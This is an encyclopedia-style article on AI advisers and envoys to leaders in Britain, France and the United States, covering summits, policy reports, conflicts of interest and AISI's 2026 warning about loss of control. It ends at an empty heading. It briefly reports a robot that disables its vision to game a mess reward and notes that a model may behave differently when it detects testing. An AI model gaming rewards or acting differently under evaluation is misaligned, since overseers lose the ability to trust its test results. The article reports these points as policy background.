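# AI advisers and envoys to presidents and prime ministers

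## What these posts are and how they began

Presidents, prime ministers and other national leaders pick AI advisers and envoys to help them with artificial intelligence. Some give the leader private advice. Others prepare international AI summits, coordinate government departments, or run a department themselves. White House officials were writing AI policy by 2016, and the United Arab Emirates appointed the first AI minister, Omar Al Olama, in 2017. Most of the other posts date from 2023 or later, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

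### Five kinds of post

Titles are a poor guide to power, so these posts are better compared by who appoints the holder, whom the holder answers to, what the holder can decide, and whether the holder may keep outside work. In the United States, "czar" is an informal term for a White House official who coordinates one subject across agencies. The US science adviser counsels the president on science and technology and usually also directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress set up in 1976.

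| Post | Who appoints | Answers to | Can decide | Outside work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal adviser | The leader | The leader | Nothing: no department, budget or legal power | Often, under conflict-of-interest rules |
| Envoy | The leader | The leader | How to prepare and negotiate a summit, within the leader's instructions | Often |
| Czar | The US president | The president, often through senior staff | How agencies coordinate; they keep their own legal powers | Yes, for a special government employee |
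| Science adviser | The US president; the Senate must also confirm an OSTP director | The president, and Congress on OSTP's work | OSTP's own work | Rarely |
| Minister | The prime minister or president | The leader and, in most systems, parliament | Policy, spending and draft laws within the minister's remit | Rarely |

Outside work can create a conflict of interest, meaning a private financial or career interest that could affect an official's public advice. American law allows officials classed as special government employees to keep a private job under special ethics rules, but they may serve at most 130 days in a year.

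Some officials fit more than one row. Michael Kratsios, whom Donald Trump chose before returning to office in January 2025, is both science adviser and OSTP director, and only the directorship needs Senate approval, according to Physics World's *Trump nominates AI experts for key science positions*. Jay Clayton became the White House AI czar in October 2026 while serving as director of national intelligence, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. The intelligence post gives him powers that no czar has by title alone. His task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that it adopted its charter in mid-October.

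People without an AI title can also hold power over AI policy. Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, directed the departments and agencies that handle it for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. Reporting lines can change without any change in the law. In November 2026, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* carried an Associated Press report, based on unnamed sources, that the White House had arranged for the Commerce Department's AI safety centre to report informally to a White House office.

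The table below lists the main holders. "From" marks the start of a post only.

| Country | Leader served | Person | Title | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Rishi Sunak | Matt Clifford | Representative for the AI Safety Summit | 2023 |
| United Kingdom | Keir Starmer | Matt Clifford | Adviser on AI opportunities | January–July 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Keir Starmer | Jade Leung | AI adviser | From 2025 |
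| France | Emmanuel Macron | Anne Bouverot | Special envoy for the AI Action Summit | From 2024 |
| United States | Barack Obama | Ed Felten | Deputy US chief technology officer | 2015–2017 |
| United States | Donald Trump, Joe Biden | Lynne Parker | Director, National AI Initiative Office | 2021–2022 |
| United States | Joe Biden | Alondra Nelson | OSTP deputy director for science and society | 2021–2023 |
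| United States | Joe Biden | Arati Prabhakar | OSTP director and science adviser | 2022–2025 |
| United States | Joe Biden | Ben Buchanan | Special adviser on AI | 2023–2025 |
| United States | Donald Trump | Lynne Parker | OSTP principal deputy director; executive director of PCAST | January–August 2025 |
| United States | Donald Trump | Michael Kratsios | OSTP director and science adviser | From 2025 |
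| United States | Donald Trump | David Sacks | Special adviser for AI and crypto | From January 2025 |
| United States | Donald Trump | Sriram Krishnan | Senior policy adviser on AI | From 2025 |
| United States | Donald Trump | Dean Ball | OSTP adviser on AI and emerging technology | April–August 2025 |
| United States | Donald Trump | Jay Clayton | Head of the AI task force ("czar") | From October 2026 |
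| UAE | Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum | Omar Al Olama | Minister of state for AI | From 2017 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | Evan Solomon | Minister of AI and digital innovation | From May 2025 |
| South Korea | Lee Jae-myung | Ha Jung-woo | Senior presidential secretary for AI | From June 2025 |
| Italy | Giorgia Meloni | Paolo Benanti | Chair, commission on AI and information | From January 2024 |
| Vatican | Pope Francis | Paolo Benanti | Adviser on AI | By 2024 |

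Turnover is high, especially in Washington. Ball stayed about four months, and Krishnan has since announced that he is leaving too, according to NTD's *Former Musk Adviser Sriram Krishnan Leaving White House AI Role*.

### How to tell whether an adviser mattered

Advisers often get credit or blame for things the leader would have done anyway. One way to check an adviser's influence is to see whether their words or recommendations appeared in a law, an order or a budget. Another is to see whether the leader was already committed to the policy. A president who campaigned on it did not need an adviser to persuade them, though the adviser may still have shaped the details. It also helps to look at what happened after the adviser left, since a policy that continues, especially after a change of government, has found other support.

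None of these tests is conclusive on its own. Government documents usually have many authors, and after an election a new government can discard good advice along with bad.

### What they mean by "risk"

Officials often mean different things by "AI risk." Misuse risk is the chance that people will use AI to do serious harm, for example with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Loss of control is the chance that AI systems will act against human intentions and nobody will be able to correct them. Present harms include discrimination, surveillance, fraud and lost jobs. A fourth meaning is the risk of falling behind rivals, which has more to do with other countries than with the technology.

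These worries lead to different policies, since someone who fears loss of control may want powerful models held back for testing, while someone who fears China may want them sooner. Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Clayton described the task force's purpose as ensuring that "we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and that Americans' interests come first. The fear of too little AI dates back at least to July 2016, when Jason Furman, who chaired Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, said that the biggest worry about AI was not having enough of it.

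### Ed Felten and the 2016 reports

Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, was working in OSTP as deputy US chief technology officer when the Obama administration set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI in May 2016. He co-chaired it with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Twenty departments and agencies were represented, including the Department of Labor and the CIA. OSTP held five public workshops and collected 161 written responses, and in October the National Science and Technology Council published the subcommittee's report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

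Its 23 recommendations included more federal money for basic AI research, better sharing of safety data on vehicles and aircraft, ethics teaching for computer science students, and a single government policy on autonomous weapons. The subcommittee also asked agencies to test AI systems for accuracy and fairness before relying on them for decisions about individuals. It did not propose a new regulator. For AI in products the government already regulated, such as cars, officials were to start with the existing rules and consider whether they needed adapting.

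The paper expressed little alarm about long-term risk but did not dismiss it. It described how machines might improve themselves until humans could no longer understand or control them, with extinction as the worst case. But it agreed with what it described as the private-sector consensus, that general AI (a system at least as capable as a person across all cognitive tasks) was at least decades away. It concluded that concerns about general AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified: work on today's security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on the later ones.

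That argument depends on how much time there is. Over decades, work on small failures builds the skills for large ones. With much less time, a government might need powers it would not otherwise seek, such as a way to stop a dangerous model's release. In case time was short, the paper asked the subcommittee to watch for milestones and report regularly to senior officials. One milestone was transfer learning, where a system trained on one task picks up others quickly. For example, a model that learns to translate English into Spanish might then learn more easily to write poetry in Russian. Language models reached that point within a few years. The paper also foresaw that commercial competition might make AI laboratories more secretive and progress harder to follow.

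They also took the technical side of control seriously. They borrowed a set of problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper co-written by Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic. In one of these problems, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its own vision.

A second report, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), followed on 20 December. Felten was not one of the five senior officials who signed it. The report cited estimates that automation threatened between 9 and 47 percent of jobs over the next decade or two, a wide range that mostly reflects how little anyone knew. It projected that the losses would fall hardest on lower-paid and less-educated workers. It recommended investing in AI, training people for new work, and strengthening the safety net for those who lost jobs, including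 through unemployment insurance and wage insurance.

The December report carried out one of the October recommendations, but this is weak evidence of Felten's influence, because the October cover letter had already promised that report. The administration left office a month later. The most lasting result was a companion document to the October report, a federal plan for AI research, which officials updated under later presidents. Much of the credit for that belongs to Lynne Parker.

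### Lynne Parker and the National AI Initiative Office

Parker, a computer scientist from the University of Tennessee, served under Obama, Trump and Biden. Federal News Network credited Parker with leading work on the first federal AI research plan and its updates. Parker was also the first director of the National AI Initiative Office, which opened inside OSTP in January 2021.

Unlike Felten's subcommittee, the office was established under a statute. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, part of that year's defence bill, Congress told the OSTP director to set up the office and appoint its head. The Act gave it four jobs: support the interagency and advisory committees on AI, act as a point of contact for companies, universities and states, consult the public, and help agencies adopt the results of federal research. None of these jobs let Parker tell a company or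 another agency what to do, but a new president could not cancel the mandate by executive order. Parker left in 2022, after seven years of federal service.

In January 2025 Parker returned as second-in-command at OSTP and as executive director of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), an outside panel that only makes recommendations. Physics World called the PCAST job a new position. That seems wrong, because OSTP (2023) already listed a deputy executive director of PCAST among its staff. Trump appointed the council's first members on 25 March 2026 (White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, 2026), about seven months after Parker had left.

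So any influence Parker had in 2025 came through OSTP. MeriTalk's *Lynne Parker Departs White House OSTP* quoted a farewell post in which Parker described a single goal, to "help the Office hit the ground running", and listed initiatives on AI innovation, education and drones. Parker left just after the administration published its AI plan, according to a report on FedScoop's *Dean Ball* page.

### Alondra Nelson and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

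Nelson, a sociologist and OSTP's deputy director for science and society, started from present harms. OSTP announced the project in October 2021 and spent a year hearing from workers, students, companies and campaigners. It published OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) in October 2022, with five principles:

- Safe and effective systems: developers should test a system before use and monitor it afterwards, and be ready to withdraw it or never deploy it.
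- Protection from algorithmic discrimination: designers should check for unjustified differences in how a system treats people by race, sex, age, disability and other protected traits.
- Data privacy: systems should collect only the data they need, and people should have a say in its use.
- Notice and explanation: people should know when an automated system affects them, and how it reached its result.
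- Human alternatives: people should be able to opt out where appropriate, and reach a person who can fix a mistake.

The cases behind these were concrete. In announcing the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, three officials, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), wrote about people whom AI systems had already hurt rather than what a future AI might do. They mentioned fathers whom police had wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, and Black patients who missed out on kidney transplants after an AI system underestimated their risk.

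The Blueprint gave nobody a legal right, since OSTP's disclaimer said it was non-binding, was not US government policy, and did not limit any lawful activity of a government agency, including policing and national security. This drew objections from several sides. ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union welcomed the principles but wanted no "loopholes or carve-outs", in a comment collected in The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said the administration must make its own systems meet the goals. The HR Policy Association, which represents employers, observed in *White House Issues "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* that a "blueprint" was a step back from the bill of rights the White House had first called for.

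To find out whether the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had changed anything inside government, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold searched the public records of 15 federal departments a year after its publication (*Who Followed the Blueprint?*, 2024). Only five departments mentioned it (Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs). Twelve had done something in line with at least one of its principles, but often they had started earlier or were obeying older executive orders. The Treasury, for example, appointed a responsible AI official in December 2022 to comply with an order Trump had signed in 2020. Lage and colleagues judged the Blueprint's effect "limited to non-existent", but acknowledged that officials may follow advice without recording it, which only interviews could show.

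The Blueprint does little better on the other tests. Biden had ordered the government to pursue racial equity on his first day in office, long before Nelson's team started writing, so that aim at least was already the president's. The best sign of the Blueprint's influence is that Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, issued eight months after Nelson had left, named it among the steps the order built on.

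Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, which ended the requirement that leading AI companies share safety test results with the government, as Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported. He did not need to revoke the Blueprint, since it had no legal force. Its disappearance from the White House website by itself is weak evidence of a policy change, because each new administration replaces its predecessor's site, and the text survives in the Biden archive. Roll Call's *Trump reboots AI policy* (2025) gave clearer evidence, listing protections against biased algorithms among those the new administration was scrapping.

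The Blueprint may have had more influence outside Washington. *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* credited it with a "profound influence" on many state and local laws and guidelines. Lage and colleagues looked only at federal departments, so their finding does not count against that claim.

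## Personal advisers and summit envoys in Britain and France

Most of a summit envoy's work happens before the leaders arrive. The envoy helps decide whom to invite, finds out what each government is willing to sign, and redrafts the final statement until enough governments accept it. In August 2023 Rishi Sunak gave this job to Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, who had about three months to prepare the first global summit on AI safety.

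### The Bletchley summit

Clifford was a technology investor. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky science. Black was a career official who had been deputy national security adviser and Britain's "sherpa", or chief negotiator, for the G7 and G20. Clifford's term ran from 1 August to 2 November 2023, the last day of the summit, according to *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), a British government register.

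The most disputed decision was to invite China. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, publicly urged him to withdraw the invitation. Sunak argued that a serious plan for AI had to include the countries that lead in it. China's vice-minister of science and technology joined the first day's talks, but China was not part of the second day, when a smaller group of governments and companies discussed the testing of new models.

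Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which committed them only to further talks. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. The declaration covered misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and the difficulty of keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions.

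The second day produced a more practical agreement, in which companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind accepted that governments should help test their new models before and after release. This too was voluntary, and a company would have faced no penalty for releasing a model without waiting for the tests. Politico reported in April 2024 that several companies had still not given the British government early access. By the end of that year, though, British and American government testers had examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

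Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, before he appointed either envoy, so the idea was not theirs. The AI Safety Institute, which he launched around the time of the summit, was not their idea either. It grew out of an existing government taskforce under another investor, Ian Hogarth. The envoys' contribution is easier to see in the guest list and in the declaration, which the United States and China were far from certain to agree on.

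The institute has remained important for longer than the declaration. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, the second Labour prime minister since the election, credited Sunak for it and called it a "global asset", according to a transcript that the Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) published as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

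### Anne Bouverot and the Paris summit

Emmanuel Macron gave his envoy, Anne Bouverot, a broader brief. She was a former head of the mobile operators' trade body GSMA and chaired the board of the École normale supérieure in Paris when Macron chose her to prepare the AI Action Summit of February 2025. Its five themes were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, which had been the whole subject of the Bletchley summit, fell mainly under trust in AI.

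This wider agenda produced Current AI, a foundation to pay for open data and tools that serve the public. It started with $400 million in commitments from governments, charities and companies, and aimed to reach $2.5 billion within five years. The Bletchley summit produced no comparable funding for uses of AI that markets might neglect.

About 60 countries signed the final statement, including China and India, whose prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the summit. The United States and Britain did not. The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned in his speech against excessive regulation and said that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. Because Britain wanted more on security and the United States wanted less on safety, an envoy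 could hardly have satisfied both by changing a few words.

Safety researchers complained instead that the Paris summit had largely dropped safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it a "missed opportunity" and wanted more urgency about security risks and the speed of progress. The French organisers could point to a national institute for evaluating AI, announced just before the summit, and to the safety report commissioned at the Bletchley summit, which an international panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had published. But the leaders agreed no new safety rules for AI companies. Supporters of the Paris approach replied that present harms, jobs and access to AI mattered more to many countries than a hypothetical disaster.

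Bouverot had earlier co-chaired the French government's AI commission with the economist Philippe Aghion, and its March 2024 report gives some idea of what she brought to the agenda. The commission warned against both excessive pessimism and excessive optimism, and expected neither mass unemployment nor an automatic rise in growth. It wanted France to spend heavily to catch up. Macron did too, and announced €109 billion of mostly private investment at the summit, so he was at least as responsible as Bouverot for the turn from safety towards opportunity.

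### Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan

Britain made a similar shift, and Clifford wrote the plan for it. Less than three weeks after taking office, the Labour government put him in charge of a review of how Britain could gain from AI, which he worked on from 22 July to 3 September 2024. The government published the resulting AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025, and Clifford became Keir Starmer's adviser on AI opportunities the same day.

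The plan had 50 recommendations. Clifford wanted the government to increase public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, create "AI Growth Zones" where data centres could get planning permission and electricity faster, and open up public datasets through a National Data Library. He also asked it to keep supporting the institute that had come out of Bletchley. The government said it would take all 50 forward, as Nugent (2025) noted in *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister’s advisor on AI*, and in June 2025 it pledged £2 billion for the strategy.

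Few advisers have had more of their words reach policy than Clifford, but it is less clear how far he changed the government's mind. Starmer's ministers had promised economic growth and commissioned a plan about opportunities, so they were likely to welcome one. His influence was probably greatest on details such as the growth zones, which a minister was still listing among the government's achievements in September 2026, more than a year after Clifford had left.

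### Investments and the copyright dispute

Clifford had money in the industry he was advising on. His register listed about 40 direct investments, among them the defence AI company Helsing and the San Francisco Compute Company, as well as stakes in several private funds. The government let him keep most of them on conditions:

- He could make no new investments in AI, computing infrastructure or digital skills while he held the post.
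- He had to stay out of decisions to buy or sell existing holdings in those fields, and out of all public procurement.
- He had to stay out of investment decisions at Entrepreneur First until ten weeks after he left.
- He had to try to sell his stake in Faculty, an AI company, for no more than it was worth when he signed the agreement. By February 2025 he had sold all of it.

These rules addressed the risk that he would trade on what he learned in government. They could do little about the suspicion that an investor tends to see things as other investors do. David Sacks's outside investments raised the same worry in Washington.

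This suspicion came up in the dispute over copyright. Clifford argued that AI companies should be free to train their systems on copyrighted work, and his plan called for British rules on copying text and data to be at least as competitive as the EU's. Writers, musicians and film-makers objected that companies would take their work without paying. Referring to Clifford, Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, told the Guardian that a policy will sound like a great idea "if you only listen to those who stand to benefit", according to IT Pro's *Who is Matt Clifford?*.

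Her complaint about whom ministers listened to is fair, whatever the merits of the policy. But officials had been considering the idea for years before Clifford's review. A Conservative government proposed a wider exception for AI training in 2022 and dropped it after protests from the creative industries. Labour's consultation opened in December 2024 and favoured an exception from which owners could opt out, an approach close to the EU's. Clifford had handed in his review by then and may have strengthened the case for the policy.

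### What Clifford has said about risk

In June 2023, before he became an envoy, Clifford told TalkTV that within two years models could be able to help kill many people, though not all of humanity. Newspapers reported this as a warning that the world had two years to save itself. Clifford replied on Twitter that the headlines did not reflect his view. He thought both short-term and long-term risks were real and urgent, but said opinions varied widely and the subject needed more nuance.

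His two-year remark was about misuse, and his examples were new biological weapons and large cyberattacks. The headlines applied it to loss of control, a larger danger that he had also discussed. He put a two-year forecast for machines more intelligent than people at the most bullish end of expert opinion.

Clifford drew criticism from two sides for this mixture of interests. Some people told the Financial Times that he paid too much attention to extreme risks and too little to bias, inaccuracy and the economic benefits of AI. IT Pro reported that another critic found it "puzzling" that someone could go from running a safety summit to practically writing the government's AI strategy. A person can consistently believe that AI is both dangerous and profitable, as most leading AI companies say they do. But the change in his work does mean that his agenda depended a good deal on what the prime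 minister of the day had asked him for.

Clifford left the adviser's post at the end of July 2025, about halfway through a one-year term, to spend time with a sick relative. He wrote that he intended to devote his career to "making AI go well for the UK and the world".

### The move to Anthropic

His next big job was at Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI tests. On 2 September 2026 he announced that he would become its managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America, and stay on as chair of ARIA. Two days later Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she described the new post as a "global lobbying role" and said there was a "clear conflict of interest" in keeping both jobs, since much of the research ARIA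 funds involves AI. She asked how the government had assessed the conflict, and whether it would consider any conflict too serious for recusal to solve.

Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA on 7 September. He said he was leaving so that his new role would not become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work", as Jones (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*. However, the Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out, according to Stan (2026) in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*. Onwurah called the resignation the right decision but wanted her questions answered.

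The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), replied on 18 September that officials had known about the Anthropic job since 31 July. In August they had agreed that Clifford could keep the chair if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help it. He would now stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. Under tighter rules for that period, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how the safeguards were working. McDonald also ordered a review of how his department handles conflicts of interest, but he did not say whether any conflict would be too serious to manage.

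The civil service had examined and approved the arrangement a month before it became public, and it ended five days after the public learned of it. Nothing in the letters suggests that Clifford misused information or favoured Anthropic. The officials seem to have asked whether they could manage the conflict and paid less attention to whether anyone outside would trust the result. The letters discussed Clifford only in relation to his post at ARIA. They did not address what he had learned as the prime minister's adviser or how he should deal with former colleagues on Anthropic's behalf.

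### Jade Leung

In August 2025, Starmer replaced Clifford with Jade Leung, who already worked in government. She was AISI's chief technology officer and had previously led governance work at OpenAI, which she left in 2023, according to Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. She reported to both the prime minister and the science and technology secretary, and split her time between Downing Street and AISI.

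This gave her a technical staff who tested the newest models and could tell her what they had found, which Clifford had lacked in the same job. It also meant that her advice might affect the budget and importance of a body she partly worked for. Her brief was wider than his, at least on paper. The government's announcement, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), describes her job as helping Britain both gain from "transformative AI" and prepare for its impacts.

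Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In the same announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building up AISI, securing an AI agreement with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones. Clifford had recommended the zones, and several departments and local councils also worked on them, so Narayan's thanks are weak evidence of how much credit she deserves for them. Her part in AISI is better established, since she worked there almost from the start.

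### Burnham's AI Taskforce

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and made Narayan the first AI minister to attend cabinet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*. A few days later he set up the AI Taskforce to direct the government's AI strategy and expand the use of AI in public services.

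Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the Covid-19 pandemic, chairs the Taskforce and reports directly to Burnham. The Taskforce answers to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and head of the civil service. Burnham also moved AISI from the old department to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, where the Taskforce sits, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Ollie Ilott became director general in August and leads the Taskforce's daily work (Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026).

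A personal adviser therefore has more competition than Clifford did. Burnham can now get advice on AI from a chair, a cabinet-level minister and a testing institute. All three are close to his office, and two have staff to carry out decisions. When Leung stepped back, the government promised a new adviser "in due course". On 22 October Burnham was still looking for someone to cover jobs for new graduates, frontier AI and public services, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which cited the Guardian. No successor appears to have been announced by early December.

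### The letters of November 2026

The most alarming advice a British prime minister is known to have received on AI came while the adviser's post seemed to be empty. Two AISI directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and he asked them to publish the letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

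They also warned him that a sharp acceleration might already be under way by the time there was clear evidence of it (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). They saw "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The subcommittee that advised Obama in 2016 had planned to watch for milestones and adjust policy as they came, which only works if the milestones appear early enough.

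Some of their evidence came from AISI's own tests of how long a cyber task AI can complete by itself. That length had been doubling every eight months. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the doubling time had fallen below five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models since then were improving faster still. Over two years, doubling every eight months makes the tasks eight times longer, while doubling every five months makes them about 28 times longer. These figures measure hacking skill and do not directly show whether AI can improve itself or whether people can control it. AISI was relying more on judgement for those questions, which is presumably why it stressed its uncertainty.

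Burnham took the warning to the Liaison Committee, a panel of senior MPs, the next day. A cyberattack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and he said the attack's speed and nature pointed to the use of AI (Liaison Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He told the MPs that AI that can improve itself without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, attributed those words to AISI's letter, but in Byrne's transcript they are Burnham's own comment on the letter, which was more careful.

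He wanted countries to agree on four principles: people must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the wrong hands. He suggested that the experts might work inside the companies. Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" along these lines during its G20 presidency in 2027. At home he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That evening Downing Street published his two-page letter to the Liaison Committee (Burnham, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*, 2026).

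This was a change of emphasis. When Burnham launched the Taskforce in July, he talked about growth and public services, and its published remit did not mention loss of control. Asked where the new position had come from, he named AISI, other leaders and the AI companies, some of which had told him that government needed to step in. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. Byrne suggested another source, a report on AI safety that MPs had published a fortnight before and that contained many of the same principles. None of the four principles is yet law, and AISI has yet to publish the draft international standards that Burnham promised before the G20 meets in Miami.

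## White House AI advisers and czars under Biden and Trump

Most White House AI policy consists of getting agencies to use powers they already have. The Commerce Department can restrict chip exports, and the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive their customers. Advisers can't do these things themselves, so they draft orders for the president to sign, set deadlines for agencies, settle disputes between them and press those that fall behind. Agency heads cooperate as long as they believe the adviser speaks for the president.

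### Biden's team

Joe Biden had no official AI czar, but his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, came closest. Reed had worked for Biden on and off since the Obama years and could call a cabinet secretary directly. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University scholar of AI and cybersecurity, became special adviser on AI in 2023. Arati Prabhakar, an engineer who had run the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, directed OSTP and was Biden's science adviser. In 2023 she showed him ChatGPT by having it explain a Supreme Court case between New Jersey and Delaware to a first-grader.

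The team began by seeking promises from companies, which take weeks to get, because passing a law can take years. Reed oversaw the effort, Buchanan helped negotiate the terms, and Prabhakar made the case for them in public. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to test their models before release, partly with outside experts. They also agreed to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, and to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief could use them to run a copy of the model. Eight more companies signed in September.

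The White House could not punish a company that broke its voluntary commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, later scored 16 signatories on what they had disclosed. On average, the companies earned just over half the available points overall, but only 17 percent for protecting their model weights. Secrecy may partly explain the low score on weights, since a company has good reasons not to publish how it guards its most valuable files.

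Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 made one of these promises mandatory. He issued it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government and share the results of its safety tests, but it could still release the model if the results were bad. No model was then known to have used that much computing. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data.

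The rest of the order mostly assigned tasks to agencies, with deadlines running from a month to about a year. Reed chaired a new White House AI Council to make sure the agencies carried them out. In April 2024, Prabhakar's office published rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA, to make it hard to buy the parts of a dangerous virus. Buchanan worked on the order and then on an October 2024 national security memorandum, in which Biden set out how the armed forces and intelligence agencies could use AI.

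Before joining the administration, Reed had worked on children's privacy and helped negotiate California's privacy law. In early 2024 he said that voice cloning kept him up at night, because people would stop answering the phone if they could not tell a real voice from a fake one. Prabhakar talked about a wide range of dangers, from fraud and bias to weapons, and about how little anyone understood how the models worked internally. She compared them with medicines, which doctors can prescribe with confidence after trials even when nobody knows exactly how they work. The comparison supports testing, but an AI model, unlike a drug, may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

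Buchanan was the most concerned of the three about coming advances in AI. In March 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein that AI that deserved to be called artificial general intelligence would probably arrive during Trump's term. He wanted the United States to build such systems before China did, chiefly because of their potential uses in espionage and cyberwar, and had no ready answer about the jobs they might replace. In 2016 Ed Felten's subcommittee had estimated that general AI was at least decades away.

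Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised this in July 2024, so no adviser needed to persuade him. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order and undo whatever conflicted with his own policy. Much of it survived, mostly the parts that placed little burden on AI companies. Agencies kept the chief AI officers Biden had made them appoint. The Commerce Department kept its AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Trump's own AI plan brought back screening of synthetic DNA.

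### Michael Kratsios

Michael Kratsios has held senior technology posts in both Trump administrations. He came to the White House in 2017 from the investor Peter Thiel's firm and became US chief technology officer in 2019. He worked on Trump's first AI order, which made AI research a federal priority, and on guidance for regulators on avoiding rules that would needlessly hold AI back. He also took part in international agreements, including the OECD's principles for trustworthy AI, which the United States and dozens of other countries adopted in 2019, and the Global Partnership on AI, which the United States joined in 2020. Kratsios presented the partnership as a way for democracies to counter China.

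In his second, bigger job as science adviser and OSTP director, he helped lead the writing of the 2025 AI Action Plan and has promoted a programme to export American chips, models and software as a package. His dislike of regulation has hardly changed, but he has become much more hostile to international bodies. In September 2025 he told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", and he repeated the message at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

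Kratsios argues that international bureaucracies are slow and would lock in today's ideas, and that countries should be free to choose their own rules. He also considers "so-called existential risk", social equity and climate to be ideological preoccupations that give officials an excuse to take control. He thinks free countries will gain more by adopting American technology than by negotiating over it.

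The UN proposals before Kratsios were much weaker than this suggests. Governments had just agreed to set up a scientific panel and an annual discussion, neither of which could impose rules on companies or countries. Kratsios might reply that such bodies tend to grow, but he has offered no international answer to dangers that cross borders, such as a stolen model or an AI-assisted epidemic, and buying American technology does not provide one.

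### David Sacks

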